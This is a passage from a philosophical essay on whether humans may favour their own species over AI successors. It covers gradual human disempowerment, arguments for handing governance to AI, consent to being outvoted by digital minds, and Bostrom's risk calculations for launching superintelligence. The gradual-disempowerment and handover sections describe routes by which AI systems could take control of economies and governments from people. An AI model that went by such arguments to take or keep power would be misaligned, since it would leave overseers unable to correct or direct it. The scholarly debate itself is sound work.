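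Another of Williams's arguments applies better to animals than to AI successors. He says that because animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, the only question is how we should treat them. A white man who thought the same about black people would already be prejudiced, because they can ask him to justify himself. AI successors might be able to do this too, and Williams saw that intelligent aliens would raise a new kind of question for the human prejudice.

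Williams imagines benevolent aliens who have learned to run peaceful societies and offer to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use. The aliens might then decide that things here will never improve until we are gone. He doubts that the collaborators could refuse to go without relying on the prejudice they had rejected, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?"

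Someone could answer that she is on the aliens' side, and if there is no cosmic standard, Williams can't use one to show that she is mistaken. But he does show that a person can put humans first without believing anything false about the cosmos.

### Partiality, as in a family

People also defend a preference for humans by comparing it with love for one's family. A father who saves his daughter from a fire instead of a cleverer, kinder child doesn't have to think she is worth more. One critic of successionism says she would never sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and that she feels a similar preference for her own kind. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether.

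She doesn't want humanity to stay the same for ever, and she compares two histories to explain what kind of change she would accept. In one, chimpanzees slowly evolve into humans, each generation giving birth to the next. (Strictly, humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor.) In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would accept the gradual evolution but not the takeover.

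The two histories differ in more than ancestry, because the llamas sterilise the chimpanzees. Even if they do so peacefully, they wrong any chimpanzees who want young. If the chimpanzees instead grew fond of the llamas, chose to have no more young and left them the planet, many people would still find this sad, but it would be less obviously wrong. The original story therefore seems wrong partly because of the sterilisation.

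It is also unclear whether belonging to the same species is enough of a relationship to justify favouring each other. The father has looked after his daughter, and she depends on him, while nearly all humans are strangers to each other. But humans do share a long history, and their similar bodies make it easy to understand each other's hunger or grief. Perhaps that justifies some loyalty, like that between citizens of the same country who will never meet, but much less than a father owes his daughter.

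The critic of successionism calls her preference for humans "hardwired", and others reply that evolution also gave people an urge to hurt their opponents, which most people try to restrain. A biological origin alone doesn't justify a preference. Nearly everyone who reflects on loving their own children more than strangers still endorses it. People seem less sure about loyalty to their species, partly because they have never had to choose between humans and other beings who could argue with them.

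### Conserving what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen was a socialist and wasn't defending conservative politics. He thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not just for the amount of value in it.

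*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates both ways of valuing. If Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful statue of Eve by destroying his David and reusing the material, Cohen would still keep the David, because he values that statue and not only its beauty. A bride may keep an ordinary wedding dress because she wore it, and a finer dress wouldn't be a substitute. Cohen valued human beings in both ways, because they have a certain kind of value and because they are us. He would even keep some of our bad traits, perhaps including envy, as part of what we are.

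He doesn't need to show that humans are better than the alternatives. If evolution had given us a different nature, that would have been the one to conserve.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects them to feel profound dismay, even though their own lives would be no shorter. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he explains this by saying that when we value things, we want them to last. In a lecture summarised in the University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), he argues that this disposition strongly supports concern for the people who come after us.

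Scheffler's argument may give less reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* in particular than it seems to. A composer who wants her music to last might be satisfied if machines loved and went on playing it. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks dismay at humanity's end is about losing the human practice of valuing, not particular projects. Successors who valued things of their own might continue that practice, unless the practice has to be human.

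Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view doesn't rule out most human enhancement. They argue that a thing's history often matters more than its existence. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve yesterday and wanted to destroy it to make something better, the case for letting him would be much stronger than the case for destroying the David, though both exist. They also point out that some enhancements conserve what we value. A drug that stopped ageing would preserve abilities that people now lose, and a drug that cured a husband's pathological envy might preserve his marriage.

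Pugh and colleagues distinguish improving something from replacing it. A woman who leaves her husband for a better man has replaced him, but one who helps her husband become less envious may be acting out of loyalty. Cohen's example was All Souls College in Oxford, which he wanted to keep its identity without staying exactly as it was. The college could install electricity in a week without losing its character, but a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it even if built slowly. Pugh and colleagues call changes that respect a thing's history and character "organic", and admit the idea is hard to define.

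By this standard, a conservative could more easily accept some versions of Case 4, in which people gradually transform themselves, than Case 2, in which something kills everyone and successors follow. Cohen might not have accepted much gradual transformation, since he called it "ghastly" to imagine a man replacing his flesh, piece by piece, with perfect artificial parts.

A conservative will find it hard to condemn Case 3, in which people freely stop having children, because nobody destroys an existing person. Pugh and colleagues note that future humans don't exist yet, and that Cohen's view seems to favour extending present lives over creating new generations. A conservative can still object if he agrees with Frick that humanity has a value beyond that of the people in it.

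Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what explains it:

- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of losing things that we have become attached to. This gives us a reason to spare people who are alive during a replacement, but nobody would feel that pain after the last human had died.
- *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) considers treating historical significance as part of a thing's value. Humanity's history would then count in its favour, though good enough successors might still outweigh it.
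- Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an explanation that he calls "object-affecting". If it extends to species, extinction might be bad for humanity itself, but it is less clear what that means for a species than for a person.

### Four hard cases

A racist can use all three defences. He can say that white people matter to him, that they are his extended family, and that he wants to conserve their way of life. Someone who favours humans can reply that loyalty doesn't excuse injustice. Cohen would agree, since he thought justice always overrides the bias towards existing things. But successors could make the same reply to us. If they exist and have moral status, an owner who mistreats them because they aren't "one of us" behaves much like the racist. People who refuse to create successors are in a better position, because there is nobody for them to mistreat.

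Suppose an old man has brought up an AI with a rich inner life, and they love each other. If relationships justify partiality, he may favour it over a human stranger on the other side of the world, so the comparison with family can't support a general preference for humans once many people love machines. Someone loyal to the species would still favour the stranger. Cohen's view would give us reason to protect both, because both exist. By the same reasoning, if successors had replaced us and lived on Earth for a thousand years, a conservative should hesitate to replace them with happier humans.

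Scott Alexander's imagined alien fleet is an easier case, because people may defend their lives against attackers of any species. Suppose instead that the aliens don't attack, but ask us to stop having children so that they can move to Earth, where they would be far happier than we are. On the total view, we should agree if the gain is large enough. Williams's and Cohen's arguments and the comparison with family all give us grounds to refuse. We would hardly call the aliens prejudiced for keeping their own planet if we could make better use of it, so we can allow every species the same preference we claim for ourselves. This makes the preference look fairer, but it doesn't fully answer the comparison with racism, since some racial separatists also say that each race should keep to its own land.

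Slow biological evolution could eventually replace *Homo sapiens* with another species, but few people would call that our extinction. This is a problem for anyone whose loyalty is to the species itself. Each generation can love the next, but no one alive now loves anyone who will be born in ten thousand years, and some people say they feel no closer to those distant humans than to artificial minds. People who accept slow evolution seem to care more about continuity than about species. But a series of small, voluntary steps, with each generation bringing up the next, could also lead from humans to machines. Anyone who accepts evolution but rejects that series has to explain where the continuity breaks.

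### How strong the preference may be

Even if being human matters morally, it may not matter much. Grau separates whether it matters from how much it matters. He defends the moral importance of being human, but he finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show what could happen if species counted for nothing. Suppose that we owe concern in proportion to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about $10^{19}$ insects, so together they have as much capacity as

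$$10^{19} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{13}$$

humans. That is 1,250 times the capacity of the eight billion people now alive. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that insects feel anything, their expected capacity is 125 times ours.

In another thought experiment, humans live modestly as janitors and maintenance workers on a planet covered in server farms. There is a 1 per cent chance that the servers host a hundred trillion blissful AIs, so the expected number of AIs is a trillion, again 125 times the present human population. If each AI could be as happy as a human, strict equal concern might require humans to accept that life.

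Extra weight for humans would help only up to a point. Let $m$ be the number of times more that a judge counts human welfare than equal welfare in anyone else. The simplest break-even condition for replacement, where $q$ is the chance that the successors have welfare and $v$ is what their future would then be worth compared with ours, becomes

$$qv > m.$$

If $q$ is 0.2 and humans count double, $v$ must exceed 10 instead of 5. But if $v$ is in the millions, humans would need an enormous weight to come out ahead. A mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, and perhaps instead of five, but few people think she may let a whole city die to save that child. Someone who thinks humanity needn't give way, however many successors there would be, therefore needs a different kind of principle, such as a right not to be sacrificed.

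Equal rights would demand less of humans than equal concern for welfare. If AIs had the same rights as humans, it would be wrong for them to kill us just to increase total happiness. One objection is that superior minds deserve superior rights. A common answer is that every being above a certain level of mental ability has the same moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to place that level just below humans and deny that there is a further level above us.

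Williams discusses a similar problem raised by Robert Nozick, who argued that if people may eat animals because the animals are less clever, then much cleverer aliens may eat people. Williams points out that meat-eaters may care about how much an animal understands, not how much less it understands than people do. This reply could support equal status for humans and cleverer beings, but it would not justify giving humans priority.

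Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether we should accept the sacrifice of human interests or reject the principles that require it. We can reasonably reject a principle because its consequences seem absurd, but we should be somewhat wary of doing so here, because we are the ones who would lose.

### Permission and duty

A person may be permitted to favour humans without being obliged to. Within a family, partiality is often a duty. A father who saves a stranger's child and leaves his daughter to die has failed her. Loyalty to humanity might also be a duty, and Williams hints at this when he calls the aliens' supporters "collaborators", but he doesn't argue for it. If favouring humans is only permitted, someone who chooses not to have children so that successors can have more room does nothing wrong.

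Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review *The Moral Circle* by the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who thinks that humans have both a right and a duty to prioritise themselves to some extent, because our species is still at an early stage of its education and has to take care of itself. But he thinks that if we could one day sustainably devote most of our resources to non-humans, we might have a duty to do so. His argument therefore doesn't imply that humans should always have priority.

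Even if people are only permitted to favour humans, not obliged to, this limits what the builders of AI may do, because they can't give up that permission on everyone else's behalf. It isn't clear how many people would refuse to make way for successors. Most participants in Coleman and colleagues' study called extinction bad, but someone could give that answer and still accept a gentle replacement.

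Withholding help from others is also easier to justify than harming them. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons with money that could have helped strangers, but he may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, people may have good reason to refuse to create successors who would crowd them out, but they would need a much stronger reason to kill or enslave successors who already exist.

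## How to judge a future in which humans survive but have little influence

People could refuse to let successors replace them and still lose control of their own world. Hardly anyone thinks Case 6, in which machines crowd humans out and leave them poor, is good for the people in it. Case 5, in which machines keep humans in comfort, is harder to judge, partly because the comfort might not last.

### How Case 5 could turn into Case 6

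In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how humans could lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to run without people. Whoever was in charge had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

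Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has taken about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because those people have money. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep employing humans will lose business to firms that don't. In the version of his Harvard lecture that OpenAI published, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If its human managers only slow it down, they and the owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. Eventually the market may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

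Rulers have needed people too. Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* cites David Hume's remark that political leaders have only popular opinion to support them. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers who will obey him and taxpayers who will keep paying. If machines do the fighting and generate the revenue, he needs neither. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. This is only a tendency, since Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and every oil state so far has needed human police.

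Ideas have also depended on people. A creed that ruined everyone who believed it would soon run out of believers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles out for praise the point that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. If AIs write most of what people read and also pass ideas to each other, a creed could spread no matter how much it harmed humans.

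Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A calculation shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, humans receive 60 of them, and humans and machines both spend a tenth of their income on land. Humans then get 60 per cent of the land. Years later, the economy produces 10,000 units and humans receive 120. Their income has doubled, but a tenth of it now buys only 1.2 per cent of the land. Even if they spent their whole income on land, they would get only about 11 per cent. By then, entertainment might be almost free, while food and housing, which need land, might be too expensive.

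This calculation assumes that human income hardly grows while the economy grows enormously. If humans own the machines, their income could grow just as fast, and a government could also share out the machines' profits or reserve land for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make citizens depend on the government for everything just when it no longer depended on them. Governments support many people who produce nothing, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote and have working children who would be angry if the pensions stopped.

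*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. People who lost their jobs while they could still vote, strike and riot might well interrupt that progress. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. In their simplified model, wages also rise for a while before they collapse, so people may see little reason to object while objecting could still work.

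*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, and much of the remedy it proposes comes late in the process, when it would make sure that people's needs are met. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, and writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Neither outcome is inevitable, because AIs that cared about humans, or that reliably enforced rules made for humans' benefit, could keep Case 5 going. But people in Case 5 would no longer be able to make AIs do either, so even someone who sees nothing wrong with being powerless but comfortable has a reason to fear it.

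### Whether a loss can go unfelt

If Case 5 is stable after all and the machines will look after everyone forever, a hedonist's only remaining worry is that people might feel bored or humiliated, which better entertainment or drugs might fix.

A desire theorist has to decide whose desires count. A woman alive today who wants humanity to run its own affairs doesn't get what she wants in this future, though she may never learn of it. Her great-grandchildren, who grew up in comfort, may not share her desire, in which case they lose nothing. An AI could then remove the loss by persuading everyone to stop caring, which seems too easy. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would keep if they understood how they acquired them.

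An objective-list theorist who counts the loss of self-government against Case 5 also has to consider health, knowledge and friendship, which people there might have more of than anyone has now. She has to say how much each good matters before she can call the outcome bad overall.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the best-known thought experiment about whether only feelings matter. In it, you float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives us only the feeling of it.

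Unlike people in an experience machine, people in Case 5 know where they are and can have real friends. A closer test compares two countries whose citizens have exactly the same experiences. In the first, elections decide who governs. In the second, an AI lets people campaign and vote, but ignores the votes and announces plausible results. Nobody ever finds out. Anyone who thinks the citizens of the second country are worse off believes that people can lose something without ever feeling the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect something a little like the second country, though without the fraud. Elections would continue and politicians would still pass the laws, but AI systems would write them and advise on which to pass.

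Intuitions about Nozick's machine are less reliable than they seem. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had always lived in such a machine, roughly half said they would rather stay than wake up to an unfamiliar real life. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to change. This weakens the argument against hedonism but does not refute it, because the other half would have given up the only life they knew for a real one.

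### Four goods that can come apart

People in Case 5 could lose one good and keep another, so it helps to take them separately.

The most obvious loss is self-government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. In the most attractive versions of Case 5, people get nearly everything they ask for, so they are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would still call them unfree. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is unfree because he has no rights to protect him if the master stops being kind.

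Achievement is different, because people can achieve a great deal under a government they have no say in. Shostakovich, for example, wrote symphonies under Stalin. In Case 5 nobody would stop people from writing symphonies or proving theorems, but a machine might already have proved the same theorem, or be able to prove it in a second.

You are needed only if someone would be worse off without you. A village needs its only plumber, even a mediocre one, but it would not need a brilliant one if machines mended every pipe for free. Teslo complains that people who assume human work will end have almost no satisfying answer to how we could remain useful to one another.

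The last good is humanity's collective ability to set its own goals. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone in Case 5 might have this kind of control over her garden and her evenings while humanity had none over anything larger. They cite the objection that humanity never had such control and so can't lose it. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit grants that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent yet, but thinks it is becoming one. If so, humanity would lose the prospect of such control. A child has never run her own life either, but if her parents arranged that she never would, she would lose something important.

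According to The Harvard Salient, Ball thinks that humans are entitled to stay in charge because they built civilisation, and that AIs may at most join what remains a "human conversation". The magazine objects that he says too little about what humans should do with their control to make it worth defending. That is a fair criticism of his lecture, but a people can have the right to govern itself before it has decided what to do with that right.

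### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom asks how much would be left for people to do if technology could do everything. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs a job, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and shop for furniture. In deep redundancy, those reasons disappear too, because a pill keeps you fit, a machine puts the knowledge in your head, and an AI predicts better than you can which sofa you will like.

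Bostrom thinks a good deal survives even this. People can still feel pleasure, have rich experiences such as appreciating beauty, and do things for their own sake. They can also give themselves artificial purposes that a machine can't achieve for them, such as reaching a summit on foot. Other purposes come from ties to people and traditions, as when a friend wants you, and not a robot in your place, at her wedding.

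So people can still achieve things in roughly the way they do in sport, but no one needs what they achieve. A woman who cures a disease cares mainly that the patients recover, and she could hardly enjoy the work in the same way if a machine already had the cure and was withholding it for her sake.

In such a future, people are needed only in the sense that others want them around. That may be enough for many people, but it depends on people continuing to want each other's company. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AIs can readily supply limitless patience and affection, which most of us can't get from other humans. A friend who comes to prefer her AI companions may not mind whether you attend her wedding.

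Bostrom mostly assumes that the political problems have been solved, so he says less about self-government. It seems to be like the wedding and the climb, because part of its point is that people do it themselves. A machine could administer a country better than its citizens do, but the citizens would not then be governing themselves. People could therefore keep self-government even when nobody needed their labour. If they lose it in Case 5, it is because somebody or something else holds the power.

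### The case for accepting it

Most people already have almost no influence over history. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. For most of history, ordinary people had no vote, and many still loved their families and enjoyed their lives. Someone who would be content with such a life today may wonder why she should mind her descendants having one too.

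Chess also provides some comfort, since people still play it and watch human champions even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. It shows that people can enjoy an activity that machines do better, which was never in doubt for games. But it gives much less comfort to a doctor, because patients need the results of a doctor's work, while nobody ever needed the result of a chess game.

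Scott Alexander argues in *Against Against Handover* that some AIs might rule better than we do. He distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that humans should put their own interests first but might serve them best by putting aligned AIs in control. Aligned AIs are ones that reliably pursue what is good for people. He sees the state mainly as a service provider. We will let robots collect rubbish if they do it better than humans, and he thinks the same should go for making laws. He imagines an election in which an AI candidate is wiser, kinder and more honest than every human on the ballot, and its policies are closer to your views than any of theirs. Many voters would look for a hidden flaw, but he asks what they would do if there wasn't one.

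Alexander's argument about soldiers is harder to dismiss. He argues that would-be tyrants now fail because soldiers and workers believe in democracy and would turn against them. Robot soldiers have to take orders from someone, and that person could stage a coup. Alexander therefore suggests making the robots loyal to democracy. He admits that this is a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on the machines' loyalty. But if machines will replace soldiers anyway, refusing every kind of handover might put one human in charge of everyone else.

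In another of his proposals, everyone has an AI representative that votes as they would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and they can overrule it at any time. Those people would arguably govern themselves more than voters do now. So "handing over to AI" can mean leaving people with more power than they have today or with none.

### One person's lack of power and everyone's

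The comparison with today's powerless voter leaves out the influence people have as a group. A voter who loses her one in 60 million chance of deciding an election has lost very little, but if everyone loses theirs, nobody can remove a bad government. Similarly, an Indian farmer in 1900 would have had no measurable influence over an independent India, but British rule still kept Indians as a group from governing themselves.

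People also benefit from power that others hold. A child or a recluse who never votes is safer under a government that has to worry about the next election. In Case 5 nobody but the rulers has power, so people have no one to appeal to if the rulers stop caring about them.

Teslo makes a related complaint about the happy futures she hears people describe in San Francisco, in which humans are well kept but no longer direct their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a future or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She quotes Alexander's most ambitious proposal, which is to build a godlike AI, check that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She doubts we could ever be sure that such an AI was benevolent. Her account of the industry's mood is incomplete, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable"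 in September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) argues that no ruler could be perfectly aligned with humanity, because wishes conflict within each person and within every society. He thinks a ruler that settled these conflicts for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist, and he writes that he does not consent.

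Alexander can answer doubts about benevolence by pointing out that he has stipulated a benevolent AI, but this doesn't answer Zhou, who doesn't think the stipulation makes sense. Zhou's argument is strongest against the godlike AI and much weaker against the AI representatives, who would keep arguing on everyone's behalf, and against an AI president who has to seek re-election in four years.

Being able to vote out AI rulers would be of little use if people had forgotten how to govern. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that a successful handover makes people more likely to forget, because they don't notice that they are losing the skill while the AIs perform well, and keeping people in practice seems a waste of money. People who want to be able to take decisions back would have to keep making some of them, even when an AI would do it better.

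### Whether people can agree to it in advance

Humans could also give up power out of decency. Suppose they create digital minds, which are computer systems that have welfare, and some of these minds want to be free. People come to see that owning them is wrong, and grant them wages, property and votes. There are a million at first, and their number doubles every year. After thirteen years there are 8.2 billion, and they can outvote every human on Earth, though nobody has lied or used force.

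The digital minds might have values much like ours and still decide, for Shiller's reasons, that the resources humans use should go to happier lives on computers. Human governments already compare how much good the same money could do in different uses. The digital minds might instead keep us for the reasons people look after elderly parents or rare species, especially if we need few resources.

One argument that the original consent covers all this is an analogy with immigration. If a country admits newcomers as citizens and their descendants become the majority, the old majority can't complain merely because it loses elections. Democracy doesn't guarantee any group that it will always win. A person who grants digital minds the vote because they are her equals seems to have accepted that they may outvote her.

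But AIs, unlike immigrants, could copy themselves just before an election, so anyone who could pay for enough computers could create a majority. A rule against that would be no more prejudiced than a rule against voting twice. The consent would also need to meet the same standard as consent to extinction, so it wouldn't count if people hadn't understood that they would be outnumbered or if AIs had misled them.

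It is also unclear whether one generation can consent for the next. John Stuart Mill thought the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A vote that hands over power permanently gives up the later freedom of people who had no part in the vote, such as children and those not yet born. Ordinary constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them.

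What people agree to may also change after they agree. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument that if we hand over control to AIs at all, we should choose ones that keep thinking carefully about ethics, even if they end up far from present practice. Otherwise they might lock in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. This is a good reason to prefer such AIs, but their continued reflection makes consent harder, because nobody can know in advance which conclusions they are agreeing to live under.

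If people hand power to tools, they can set a date on which the handover ends unless they renew it. This is harder with digital minds that have moral status, because taking away their votes later would wrong them as it would wrong any other citizens. Humans could try to keep a territory, perhaps the Earth, where only they vote, while digital minds govern themselves elsewhere. But humans would have to rely on a much stronger neighbour to respect the border. People would have the most freedom to settle such terms before creating any digital minds, because no digital minds would yet have votes to lose.

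## How much your own expected fate should count

People who judge these futures expect to live through some of them or to die before they arrive. A man of eighty with a failing heart may welcome a risky technology that could cure him, while his granddaughter, who has seventy years ahead of her, wants everyone to wait. Each may suspect the other of mistaking what suits them for what is good overall.

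### Four ways your own prospects can matter

The man's cure is part of the outcome, so a fair judge counts it just as she would count anyone else's. But his is one person's interest among eight billion, so he can't tell whether an outcome that is good for him is good overall without finding out what happens to everyone else.

The patient's experience is also evidence, because he knows what it is like to be old and ill, and people who don't know often guess badly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged eighty and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who spoke on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to keep the time. This evidence should influence a stranger's verdict as much as the patient's own. But nobody can give the same kind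 of evidence about a life of a thousand years.

He may also have some permission to favour himself. Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that each of us may, within limits, give our own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. On this view, the man may spend his savings on a heart operation even if the same money would save several strangers. But the permission doesn't make his survival better for the world than theirs, and it doesn't let him risk their lives for his cure.

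Lastly, his hopes may distort his judgement. He may think the technology is fairly safe because he needs it to be. Bostrom mentions that some people may want to speed up AI for glory, profit or influence. Fear and indifference can also distort judgement, as when someone indifferent dismisses a disaster due in 2090 because she will be dead by then.

You can check whether your own fate is distorting your judgment by imagining that you and a stranger swap places in the outcome. Suppose the technology would cure an old man and kill a young woman in another country, and he thinks this would be better overall than doing without it. Now suppose that he is the young person who dies and she is the old one who recovers. The same number of people live and die, at the same ages. If he now says that the outcome is worse overall, his judgment depended on which of them he was. He may still *want* the first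 version more, since he is allowed some partiality towards himself.

The test has limits. If the man swaps places only with other sick old men, he won't notice a bias they share, so he should also try a child's place. He could try the place of someone who will be born in 2100, but a person-affecting theorist will object that someone who may never exist has no place to swap. Swapping also won't correct a mistaken belief. If he has talked himself into a low estimate of the danger, he will keep that estimate in every place he tries.

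### A personal wager

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live. A technology would give her 1,000 years if all went well and would kill her immediately if it didn't. If $p$ is the chance of death, taking the gamble increases her expected years of life as long as

$$1000 \times (1 - p) > 40,$$

so she breaks even at a 96 per cent chance of death. Someone with 5 years left breaks even at 99.5 per cent, and someone with 70 years left at 93 per cent.

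These figures treat the nine-hundredth year as worth as much as the next one, but few people value their years like that. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, even with a small bonus for winning. He models this by letting each extra year add a little less value than the one before, using a curve based on health economics research. In the simple wager, this values $n$ years at about $n^{0.74}$. She might also care less about a year the longer she has to wait for it, for example by 3 per cent per year. The table shows the highest chance of death at which the gamble would still be worth taking.

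| Years left | All years count equally | Each extra year adds less | Years discounted at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |
| 40 | 96% | 91% | 30% |
| 70 | 93% | 86% | 12% |

The 96 per cent figure depends heavily on how much she cares about the distant future, and a healthy young person who discounts it should refuse at quite modest odds.

The wager also has only two outcomes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objects that AI could do worse than kill people, for example if the powerful aligned it to themselves and used it to keep everyone else in servitude for ever. If one failure in ten led to a long life as bad as the thousand years would be good, the woman with 40 years left would break even at an 87 per cent chance of failure instead of 96.

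If a failure of the technology would kill everyone, she has more to lose than her own remaining years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's impatience, points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but can't hedge against extinction that way. A mother might accept a risky operation because her daughter would live on if she died, but refuse a gamble at the same odds that staked both their lives.

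The wager can't settle the question for everyone, because it gives different people different answers. At a 94 per cent risk, the woman with 40 years left gains expected years and her neighbour with 70 loses them, but the same decision about superintelligence affects them both. The wager also ignores people who aren't born yet, and it can't show that the woman is entitled to gamble with her neighbour's life. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Safety techniques might then encourage such actors to deploy AGI sooner, so they wouldn't always make the world safer.

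### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Bostrom applies a similar wager to everyone now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He prefers this to the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette goes on living, while about 170,000 people already die every day.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing, so everyone would face the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years or so on average. Launching at once would increase life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone was below $1 - 40/1400$, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life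 also became twice as good.

On a podcast released in November 2026, Bostrom called a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that he has offered no clinical evidence that people could live that long. The estimate assumes that ageing stops and is not evidence that it will.

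In practice people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5 per cent of the people now alive their chance of the long life, because they die first. But it also reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (0.025), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. It follows from Bostrom's formula that the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

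$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If it is already lower than that, people should launch at once. The table shows what this implies if the danger starts at 50 per cent.

| Danger falls each year by | Launch once it is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 25% | 8% | 6.5 years |

If safety work is slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, so on this model people should accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction straight away. If safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year, they should wait almost nine years, during which a fifth of those now alive would die, and then accept a 32 per cent chance.

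Bostrom adds many refinements, including discounting, diminishing value and tests that reveal how safe a system is, and concludes that they change the best launch date but not the basic result. Some of the changes are large, though. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is still much more than most people would accept. In his more detailed models, developers should often move quickly until the system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about its safety during that pause.

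Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He thinks giving priority to the worst off usually favours launching sooner. One view that favours waiting is that a life is complete at about seventy, so further years add little. A thirty-year-old who held this view could lose forty years and would gain few worth having, so she should refuse almost any risk unless life would also get much better. Bostrom replies that we place little value on great age because it now brings pain and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to cure.

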